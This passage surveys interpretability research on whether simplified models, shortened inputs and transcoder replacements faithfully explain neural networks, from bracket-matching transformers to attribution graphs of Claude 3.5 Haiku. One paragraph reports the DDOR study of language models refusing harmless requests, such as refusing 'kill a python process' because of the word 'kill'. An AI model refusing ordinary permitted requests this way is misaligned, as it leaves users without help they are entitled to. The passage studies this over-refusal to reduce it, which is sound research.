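$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m)},$$

and the head adds up information from all these positions, weighted by their shares.

The first simplification projects the keys and queries onto a few directions. To find these directions, Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and applied singular value decomposition, which orders directions by how much of the activations' total size they account for. They kept the first few. Another simplification sorts the same keys and queries into clusters and replaces each one with the centre of the nearest cluster. Both simplifications depend on the strings used to fit them. For instance, if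 none of those strings is nested deeper than 10, there is no cluster for depth 12, so a bracket at that depth shares a centre with shallower ones.

One-position attention gives all the attention to the key with the highest score, and it needs no data. This is a natural simplification because the second head already puts nearly all its attention on one bracket in most cases.

Friedman and colleagues compared the original and simplified networks by their final predictions and attention shares. They measured the difference in attention shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence.

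### One version does worse than the original and another does better

Projection and clustering matched the original well on seen structures and less well on unseen structures and greater depths. Someone who studied the projected network would therefore expect the original to fail on many new strings that it gets right.

Unfamiliar data can't fully explain the projection's failure. Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh strings drawn in the same way as the training strings. Almost all had new structures, because long structures rarely repeat, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with unseen structures. The projection therefore failed even on the kind of string it was fitted to. Strings with seen structures were an easier test, partly because they were all short (at most 30 symbols).

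One-position attention agreed closely with the original on both seen and unseen structures. At greater depths it agreed less, but was slightly more accurate than the original. For example, if the original gives 40% of its attention to the correct bracket, a `{`, and 30% to each of two `[` brackets, the two wrong brackets together outweigh the correct one, and the network may answer `]`. With one-position attention, the network uses only the `{` and answers `}`. Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified version did better mainly in cases like this, where the original gave the correct bracket the largest share of its attention.

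This is also unfaithful, because an explanation has to predict what the original does, including its mistakes. For safety, this error is arguably worse than the projection's, because it hides real failures instead of raising false alarms. The one-position network closely matched the original on unseen structures but not at greater depths, so passing one test on unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee passing another.

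### What the discarded directions did

Every bracket changes the depth by exactly one, so odd positions have odd depths and even positions have even depths. An opening bracket and the position that must attend to it have the same depth, so they are an even number of positions apart. The network strongly represents whether the depth is odd or even, with one of the leading directions separating the two.

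The simplified networks kept this distinction but lost some finer ones. On unseen structures, they usually attended to a bracket that was too early by an even number of positions. In the example string, this would be like attending to the `[` at position 1 instead of the `{` at position 5, and answering `]`.

A small calculation shows how a projection can cause this. Suppose a string has four opening brackets, at depths 1 to 4, with these keys:

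| Depth | Key | Score with both directions | Score with the first direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, −1) | 24 | 25 |
| 2 | (−5, −1) | −26 | −25 |
| 3 | (5, 1) | 26 | 25 |
| 4 | (−5, 1) | −24 | −25 |

The query is (5, 1), which matches depth 3. The first direction has a variance of 25 and the second a variance of 1, so the first explains 96% of the variance. With both directions, the bracket at depth 3 gets 88% of the attention. Without the second direction, it ties with the bracket at depth 1, and each gets 50%. But if the string had no bracket at depth 1, dropping the second direction would make almost no difference. Short strings may be easy for the projected network because they contain fewer wrong brackets to confuse with the right one.

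Attention depends only on the differences between the keys' scores. A low-variance direction can determine which of the two best keys scores higher, while one with high variance may only rule out keys that were never close. Variance explained doesn't distinguish between these cases, and CKA also gives little weight to low-variance directions.

Keeping more directions helped only partly. With eight, the simplified network made much the same mistakes as the original at shallow depths, where both sometimes attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low. But it did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. When Friedman and colleagues plotted the keys and queries of deeper strings, the new depths fell roughly where they expected but were crowded together. They suggest that the original may separate these depths using directions that a fit to shallower strings discards.

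*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also gives direct evidence that the share of variance a feature explains can be a poor guide to its importance. A network learned to answer an easy and a hard yes-or-no question about each input, and it answered both perfectly on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the answer to the easy question explained over 50% of the variance and the answer to the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy question and almost nothing for the hard one. The difference arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap but didn't remove it.

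### Predicting the next character of a program

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on transformers they had trained to predict the next character in Java code, each with four layers and four heads per layer. They simplified one head at a time and measured agreement with the original model only on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was no lower on Java code nested more deeply than the training data, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket.

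The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the program, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. It was largest for repeated names, where simplifying one head to 16 of its 64 directions reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. This head appears to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Like bracket matching, this requires picking out one particular earlier position. The model can usually predict a space or keyword from the characters just before it, so a small error in attention matters less.

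On SCAN, a task of translating simple instructions into commands, the simplified networks still closely matched the originals when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, but the match was slightly worse on longer sequences.

### Projecting the keys of large language models

All these networks were tiny, and Friedman and colleagues left open whether larger ones behave the same way. Work on reducing the memory language models use provides some evidence. These models store the keys of earlier words along with their values, the information that attention passes on. In *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference*, Staniszewski and Łańcucki (2025) compressed this store in models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights by projecting it onto principal components and rounding the results. They fitted the components only once, on a mixture of web text and worked mathematics.

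Staniszewski and Łańcucki compressed the keys and values in Llama 3.1 8B about 64-fold, and accuracy on school mathematics barely changed, at 57.2% compared with 56.8% without compression. But they had exempted the first four words or word fragments, which receive a lot of attention and which the projection reproduces badly. Compressing these as well reduced accuracy to 1.6%.

Stronger compression caused the kind of damage expected from the smaller networks. With keys compressed 256-fold and values 32-fold, accuracy in mathematics was still 57.1%, but accuracy at looking up one item in a long list was only 48.6%, compared with 99.3% under 16-fold compression. Compressing keys 32-fold and values 256-fold instead, which made the keys more precise, raised lookup accuracy to 71.9%. These figures measure accuracy, not agreement with the original model.

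The data used for fitting often matters little. *TriAttention* (2026), another compression method, reached 46.7% accuracy when fitted on chat conversations and 46.2% when fitted on the code of Google's homepage. For *RACE* (2026), changing the data shifted most task scores by less than 6%. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) found that approximations of keys carry over between subjects much better than approximations of values. However, Staniszewski and Łańcucki found that fitting their components on program code lowered scores in mathematics, although the model could still look things up.

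### Explanations of large models on new inputs

Interpretability researchers usually simplify large models with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, or features. They often judge these by variance explained, which can be even more misleading in large models than in the bracket network. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the variance in the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. But a few enormous activations put about 99.9% of that variance along a single direction. If w is this direction's share of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

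$$\text{error outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1-w}.$$

For Qwen, the true figure was about 890 times the reported one, so the autoencoder missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the other directions by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

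Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that a model's most active directions rotate when the kind of text changes, while an autoencoder's features stay aligned with the old text. They adjusted the features using about 2,000 activations from the new text. On prompts designed to provoke false answers, putting GPT-2's autoencoder into the model raised the prediction loss by 0.041 before the adjustment and by 0.002 after it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the increase fell only from 0.065 to 0.060, so most of that error must have had another cause or needed a better remedy. In one test with GPT-2, rotating the features onto the new text's main directions without refitting them made the explanation worse at identifying features that affect the answer.

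A circuit can fail when details of the prompt change, even if the task stays the same. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, gave models prompts that say which object is in which box and ask what one box contains. They varied details such as which object the question was about, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Across four tasks and three models, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B recovered 93% of the model's preference for the right answer when the question was about the first object, but only 27% when it was about the eighth.

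The model may use different mechanisms for the first and eighth objects. If so, the circuit explains the first variant well, and the mistake is presenting it as an explanation of the whole task. Testing the circuit on more variants would reveal this, but merging the variants into one dataset might not. When Rai and colleagues mixed two different tasks, the standard method returned a single circuit that scored well on both and contained parts of both mechanisms.

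Replacing a word with a synonym can change an explanation. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) made one such replacement in a sentence and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The average overlap (the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either) ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across the models and types of features. But GPT-2's predicted next word also changed for 21% of these edits, so a faithful explanation should sometimes change too.

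Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification to calculate an upper limit on an autoencoder's error over a whole region of activations, including untested ones. Training that took this limit into account lowered it by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. The method can't yet cover a whole model, and it gives a limit on the size of the error but not on its effect. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for a theory that puts a limit on how much the internal computations can differ at a given level of reconstruction error.

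### When small errors are harmless

Large models tolerate some errors in their activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) examines how a small change to an early layer affects activations near the model's output. Later layers absorb much of the change, but how much depends on its direction. According to *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), normal activations lie in distinct regions, and later layers pull nearby activations back towards them. On this account, an error introduced by a simplification is harmless if it leaves the activations in the same region, but can change the answer if it moves them into another.

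The size of an error is still informative. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) replaced layers with simple approximations and compared the error for each word or word fragment with the resulting KL divergence in the output. The rank correlation was often above 0.7 in larger models, though weaker in some middle layers. A large error on a particular input is therefore a good reason to distrust the simplification there, but a low average error is weaker evidence in its favour, because the few inputs with large errors may be the ones that matter.

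Errors can also build up when researchers simplify many layers at once. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a set of transcoders raised the model's prediction loss by as little as 0.18 when each received the original model's activations. The loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 when each received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one attention head at a time, and they expect simplifying a whole circuit could widen the gaps they found.

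## Shortened and synthetic inputs that keep a model's answer

Researchers can also leave a network unchanged and simplify its input. If a shortened input gives the same output, it seems to contain whatever the network used. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, with a network that answers questions about a passage of text. For a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla, they shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The network still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

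### Removing one word at a time

The method, input reduction, depends on a measure of each word's importance. Let f(y | x) be the probability that the network gives its original answer y for the input x. The importance of a word is the drop in this probability when we leave the word out:

$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}).$$

The procedure is then:

1. Compute the importance of every remaining word.
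2. Remove the least important one.
3. If the network still gives the same answer, go back to step 1. If not, put the word back and stop.

To find the shortest remainder, Feng and colleagues also tried removing other unimportant words at each step, not just the least important one.

In another example, the passage says that the Panthers, an American football team, practised at San Jose State and their opponents, the Broncos, at Stanford University. The table shows the question at each step, with the network's confidence in the first and last word of its answer, which was always "Stanford University".

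| Question | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

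After the first step, a human reader can't tell which team the question is about.

On SQuAD, the collection these questions come from, the average reduced question had 2.27 words, and the network's confidence fell only slightly. Feng and colleagues gave people 200 questions that the network had answered correctly. People scored 80.6 for overlap with the right answer on the full questions and 31.7 on the reduced ones. When asked to choose between a reduced question and one with words removed at random, they picked the reduced one only 54% of the time. For questions about images, people's accuracy fell from 76% to 41%, while the network's confidence rose.

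### Why the remaining words may not be the ones that mattered

Suppose a network scores each phrase in a passage by adding a number for how much the phrase looks like an answer to a number for how well it fits the question. For the full question about Astor's money, "Colorado Springs experiments" gets 2 + 3 = 5 and "a new lighting system" gets 1 + 0 = 1. If the question is just "did", neither phrase fits it, so the scores are 2 and 1 and the first phrase still ranks higher. A softmax over the two scores gives the first phrase a probability of 0.98 with the full question and 0.73 with "did".

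If the same network is asked "What did Astor want Tesla to develop?", the lighting system fits the question and scores 1 + 4 = 5, while the experiments score 2. Both questions contain "did", so that word doesn't decide between the answers. The network used the rest of the question in both cases, but in the first case it would have reached the same answer without it. The reduced question shows how little of the original is enough to keep the network's answer, which may be much less than the network used.

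A simple control is to give the network an empty question. If the answer stays the same, the remaining word does not explain it. For the football question, replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would be more informative than deleting it, because a network that uses the team's name should answer "San Jose State".

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence, because the network had never been trained to give low-confidence answers to meaningless questions. To test this, they trained it further to give uncertain answers to reduced questions. Its accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same (77.4% before and 78.0% after), but the average reduced question grew to 4.97 words, and people's score on reduced questions rose to 51.6. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". Further training on randomly shortened questions did not have these benefits. The results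 support their explanation, but the more sensible reduced questions come from a retrained network and may not show what the original one used.

The part of an input that remains after shortening can be informative even if it makes no sense to people. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found that CIFAR-10 classifiers made confident predictions with 95% of an image hidden. The remaining pixels looked meaningless but followed real statistical patterns in the dataset, which were enough on their own for high accuracy on test images. Some of Feng and colleagues' results may have a similar cause. When they gave reduced sentences from a three-way classification task to a network of a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, which would be surprising if the reduced sentences worked only because of one network's quirks.

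### What to put in the gaps

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for sufficient input subsets. These are small parts of an input that keep the network's score above a chosen threshold when filler replaces everything else. Dropping any single item from a subset makes the score fall below the threshold.

Their method replaces words with filler one at a time, choosing the word whose replacement lowers the score least, until no words are left. It then restores words in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. Replacing every word first helps because the score can fall below the threshold and recover later. The method sets the restored words aside as one subset and searches the remaining words for another, repeating until the words left can no longer reach the threshold. If an input made entirely of filler already reaches the threshold, the method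 returns no subset, which rules out default answers like the one in the Tesla example.

Carter and colleagues applied this to a network that predicts how highly a beer review rates the aroma. The typical subset was 3.9% of the text. One review had three separate subsets that were each sufficient, so none of them alone can be what the network used. They also trained a second network of a different design on the same reviews, and subsets from one network were usually not sufficient for the other.

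Whether a word is sufficient to keep the model's answer depends on the filler that replaces the other words. Suppose a network adds up a score for each word in a ten-word review and calls the review positive if the total is above 2. The word "amazing" scores 3. If the filler scores 0, "amazing" plus nine fillers totals 3, so the word is sufficient. If the filler scores −0.5, the total is −1.5 and the word is not sufficient. If the filler scores 0.3, ten fillers total 3, so even a blank review is positive.

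Carter and colleagues chose their filler by replacing one random word at a time, 10,000 times. The prediction changed very little when the replacement was the average of all word representations or another random word. Zeros, the padding symbol and deleting the word all had larger effects, so they used the average. This is a sensible choice, but a review that is 96% filler is still unlike anything in the training data, and replacing single words doesn't test how the network reacts to such a review.

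Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three meanings of "sufficient" for a subset of the input. When filler replaces the rest of the input, the prediction must stay the same for one fixed filler, with high probability for a random filler, or for every filler in a stated range. The third meaning is the strictest and suits safety-critical uses, but it is very hard to check. Even with a fixed filler, finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

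Bassan and colleagues train networks to give, along with each prediction, a subset of the input that is sufficient to keep it, so the networks become familiar with partly filled inputs. On film reviews, the subsets were larger with random filler than with a fixed mask symbol. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) keeps the original network and trains only a small correction to its outputs, which also reduces the distortion from filler. Both methods may give better explanations, but they explain a changed network or changed outputs.

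### Synthetic inputs with matching activations

A stricter test compares activations as well as answers. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. As in invariance-aware stitching, they adjusted random noise until the activations it produced at one layer nearly matched those from a natural image.

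The researchers accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the natural image and if, by three measures, the two inputs' activations were far more similar than those of randomly paired images. They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten image networks in the main experiments, people recognised metamers from early layers well but were close to guessing on those from the last layers. The networks recognised the metamers as accurately as the natural images. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people had to identify a word from 793 options, and many of the late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

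Training image networks to resist tiny, deliberate changes to their inputs made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but still harder than natural images. People also tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network rather than required by the task.

A match at one layer guarantees a match at every later one. Let h_k(x) be the activations at layer k, and let F be the function that computes the next layer from them. If h_k(x) = h_k(x′), then

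$$h_{k+1}(x) = F(h_k(x)) = F(h_k(x')) = h_{k+1}(x'),$$

and the same step repeats up to the output. It doesn't work backwards, because a layer can turn two different sets of activations into the same one. For example, a layer that adds two numbers gives 8 for both 2 and 6 and 5 and 3.

The guarantee requires an exact match, because later layers can amplify a small difference. The matched layer must also contain everything that later layers use. Some networks have connections that skip layers, so Feather and colleagues matched activations only at points where these connections rejoin the main path.

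Metamers can refute an explanation. If someone claims that a late layer responds to a dog's ears, and an image without anything like ears produces the same activations, that layer can't distinguish ears from whatever is in the image. But the match gives no information about how earlier layers produced those activations.

### Same output, same activations or same response to a change

As an example, a tiny review classifier counts good words and bad words in its first layer, then subtracts the bad count from the good count in its second. It answers "positive" if the result is above zero. The table compares a full review, "good good bad", with two shortened versions. For the last column, we set the bad-word count to 1 during the run.

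| Input | Good, bad | Difference | Answer | Answer with bad count set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good good bad | 2, 1 | 1 | positive | positive |
| good | 1, 0 | 1 | positive | not positive |
| good good | 2, 0 | 2 | positive | positive |

The shortened reviews "good" and "good good" both keep the full review's answer. "Good" also matches the full review at the second layer, so any change we make there or later has the same effect on "good" as on the full review. But it responds differently to a change in the first layer. "Good good" responds to that change as the full review does, even though its second layer doesn't match. However, if we set the good count to 1, the answer for the full review is no longer positive, while the answer for "good good" still is.

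Comparing outputs is enough if the goal is only to find an input that takes less compute and gives the same answer. Matching activations are good evidence that an explanation of the later layers applies to both the original and the simplified input. To extend that explanation to earlier steps, researchers need to intervene on more than one value in those steps.

### Shortened prompts for language models

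Most recent work on prompts tests only the output. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened the worked examples in a prompt that tells a language model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They used delta debugging, a software-testing method that removes large pieces of text first and then smaller ones. Across six models, they could remove an average of 65% of the characters without changing the formulas. Labels and logical expressions mattered more than ordinary prose. But each shortened prompt had to work on only two test inquiries, so it may fail on others.

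In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same method to find out why models refuse harmless requests. They reduced "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to the word "kill", which the model also refused. When they replaced "kill" with "terminate" in the full question, the model answered. This is much better evidence than the reduction alone because it shows that the word affected the model's response to the full question. Across benchmarks of harmless requests, such replacements reduced refusals by an average of 69%. In the remaining cases, the replacement may also have sounded dangerous, or something else in the request may have caused the refusal.

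Whether a shortened prompt counts as keeping the model's answer also depends on which output researchers compare. *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) tested a tool that removed almost half of each prompt. The model's responses mostly kept their meaning, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 52.0% to 25.6%.

Matching activations is harder for language models than for image networks. Each layer has activations for every word or word fragment, and later layers can use all of them, so a shorter prompt can't match a longer one position by position. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for standard models with smooth activation functions, two different prompts almost never give exactly the same activations at the last position. They made billions of comparisons in six models and found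 no match. Researchers who compare two texts must therefore decide how similar the activations have to be to count as a match.

In *CompLLM*, Berton, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2025) train a compressor to replace every 20 word fragments of a document with 10 artificial ones. They use a hint loss for inputs, which keeps the model's activations close to the originals at every layer, but only on the answer. On very long documents, the model was much more accurate with the compressed version than with the original. In one test with a small Gemma model, accuracy rose from 2% to 38%. That is useful for answering questions, but it also means that the model doesn't process the two versions in the same way.

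The answer to one question may not depend on much of a document, so matching it doesn't guarantee a match for the next question. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, address this by compressing the keys and values that attention heads store. When a later word attends to both a document and a question, a head's output is

$$\frac{M_d\,o_d + M_q\,o_q}{M_d + M_q},$$

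where o_d and o_q are the outputs from attending to each part alone, and M_d and M_q are the total attention weights before normalisation. If M_d is 30 and M_q is 10, the document gets 75% of the attention. A compressed document that keeps o_d but has a total weight of only 15 would get 60%, so the method has to match both.

If both matched for every possible query, the head would give the same output whatever text came next. Zweiger and colleagues match them on a sample of queries, most of which they collect while the model repeats the document. This method compressed some documents up to 50-fold with little loss in accuracy. *The KV-Surgeon* (2026) has the same two aims but chooses which entries to delete based on how well the remaining ones can compensate.

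Some findings suggest that very different prompts can lead to similar internal states. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) examined scrambled prompts that models still understand. It converted the models' internal states into words and found some of the scrambled keywords in their natural order. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) replaced a prompt with a weighted sum of its middle-layer activations, added at an early layer, with some loss of accuracy. The tests mainly used short prompts that ask for facts, so the method may not work for longer texts or reasoning.

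In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, minimal prompts of the form A B C D … A B C, which a model should continue with D. Some prompts used common word fragments and others used rare ones. The standard search found different circuits for the two kinds of prompt. But when the researchers intervened by swapping activations between common and rare prompts, the models still copied correctly, so the activations were interchangeable. Researchers can test a whole explanation in the same way, by resampling inputs that it treats as equivalent.

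Makou and colleagues also trained small networks that used one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. Their tests correctly found different mechanisms for the two rules, which makes the result for common and rare fragments more convincing. Because the swaps were between minimal prompts, they don't show that the same mechanism copies a phrase in ordinary text. Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Franco's group that circuits found for individual prompts fall into families on the task of choosing the right name. An explanation of one prompt may therefore not carry over to another, as with the circuits Rai and colleagues tested.

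## A language model whose MLP layers are replaced by transcoders

Swapping activations between two prompts can show that a model treats them alike, but not which steps it takes. To follow those steps, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with transcoders, which are easier to interpret. On a set of test passages, the new version predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. They also made a version that matches the original exactly on any single prompt, but it does so by storing a correction for every error it would otherwise make, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

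### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) multiplies the activations at each position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the values of its neurons, and multiplies these by another matrix. Most of these neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained transcoders, which imitate an MLP with far more units, or features, of which only a few are active at a time. For an MLP input x, a transcoder computes

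$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has a row of W_enc, its encoder, which determines what activates it. It also has a column of W_dec, its decoder, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|.$$

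The first term is the reconstruction error before division by the variance, and the second keeps most features inactive. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate imitation of the MLP. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input and so can replace the MLP.

Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. To test faithfulness, they replaced one MLP in the model with a transcoder and measured how much the prediction loss rose. The transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders with a similar number of active features.

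With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same information often needs a new feature in every layer that amplifies it. Ameisen and colleagues instead used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the activations at one layer and add to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to \ell}\,a^{k}.$$

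Here x^ℓ is the original model's activations at layer ℓ, a^ℓ the activations of the features there, and ŷ^ℓ the prediction of the true MLP output y^ℓ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The training loss is

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

The tanh function levels off for large values, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly.

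The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. On average, 88 of them were active for each word or word fragment, and the reconstruction error was 11.5% of the variance. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with 235 active on average and an error of 21.7%.

### A full replacement and a local one

The full replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP output and leaves attention unchanged. It can run on any text, but the transcoder learned only from the original model's activations, so errors can build up from layer to layer.

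The figure of one half comes from this model. Ameisen and colleagues measured it only on words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy ones. Including the easy words would probably have raised the agreement. The selection also leaves out the original's mistakes, so the test can't show whether the replacement makes the same ones.

Half is too low for studying the original, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt and record where each attention head attends, the factors by which the model rescales its activations, and the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. The local model reuses the recorded attention and rescaling factors and adds the recorded differences, called error terms, to the transcoder's predictions. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) build the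 same kind of model for an image generator in *DifFRACT* and point out that none of these substitutions changes the output for the chosen input.

This is true because TC(x) + (MLP(x) − TC(x)) equals MLP(x) for any transcoder, however bad. Suppose an MLP takes one number and doubles it. The table shows three possible transcoders, each with an error term recorded at x = 3.

| Transcoder | Prediction at x = 3 | Error term | Local model at x = 3 | Local model at x = 4 |
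|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| x + 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| always 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three local models return 6 at x = 3, as the MLP does. If we then change the input to 4 but keep each error term fixed, only the first returns the right answer, 8. The transcoder x + 3 returns 7, even though it had no error at x = 3.

Ameisen and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the original model and its replacement respond to changes. They add that even a transcoder with zero error on all its training text might have learned a different function. Researchers have since built small networks in which a transcoder takes steps that the original doesn't.

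Recording the attention can also hide the most interesting step. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The local model reproduces this, but shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier in the text. Haiku presumably attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt", but the local model doesn't show this.

### How much of the answer comes from error terms

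When attention and rescaling are held fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and error terms. A feature's direct contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature's input. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total input is 4, and the one eighth that comes from the error term is unexplained.

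An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts of the graph. The smaller graph typically keeps about a tenth of the points and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

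Two scores measure how much depends on the error terms. The completeness score is the share of each point's input that doesn't come from error terms, averaged with more weight on influential points. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

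The replacement score is lower because the unexplained share grows with each step along a path. If 80% of the input is explained at every step, 64% is explained after two steps and 41% after four. Cross-layer transcoders do better partly because their paths are shorter. In a graph for another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer.

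A cross-layer transcoder may show a shorter path than the one the original model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at the first layer. In the longer path, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features also reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model also works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here. A replacement model can therefore score better while describing the original's steps less accurately.

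When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, the model refused. They couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal, because nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on such unusual prompts.

### Replacing Texas with California

Researchers have to intervene on the original model to find out whether it takes the steps in a graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or it might reach the answer by first identifying the state as Texas. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined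 with "capital" features to promote "Austin", and a more direct path also led from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model's answers were no longer capitals.

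In the most direct test, the researchers took the "California" features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This change should not have produced California's capital if the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. The result is good evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step, though the memorised link may also contribute to its normal answer.

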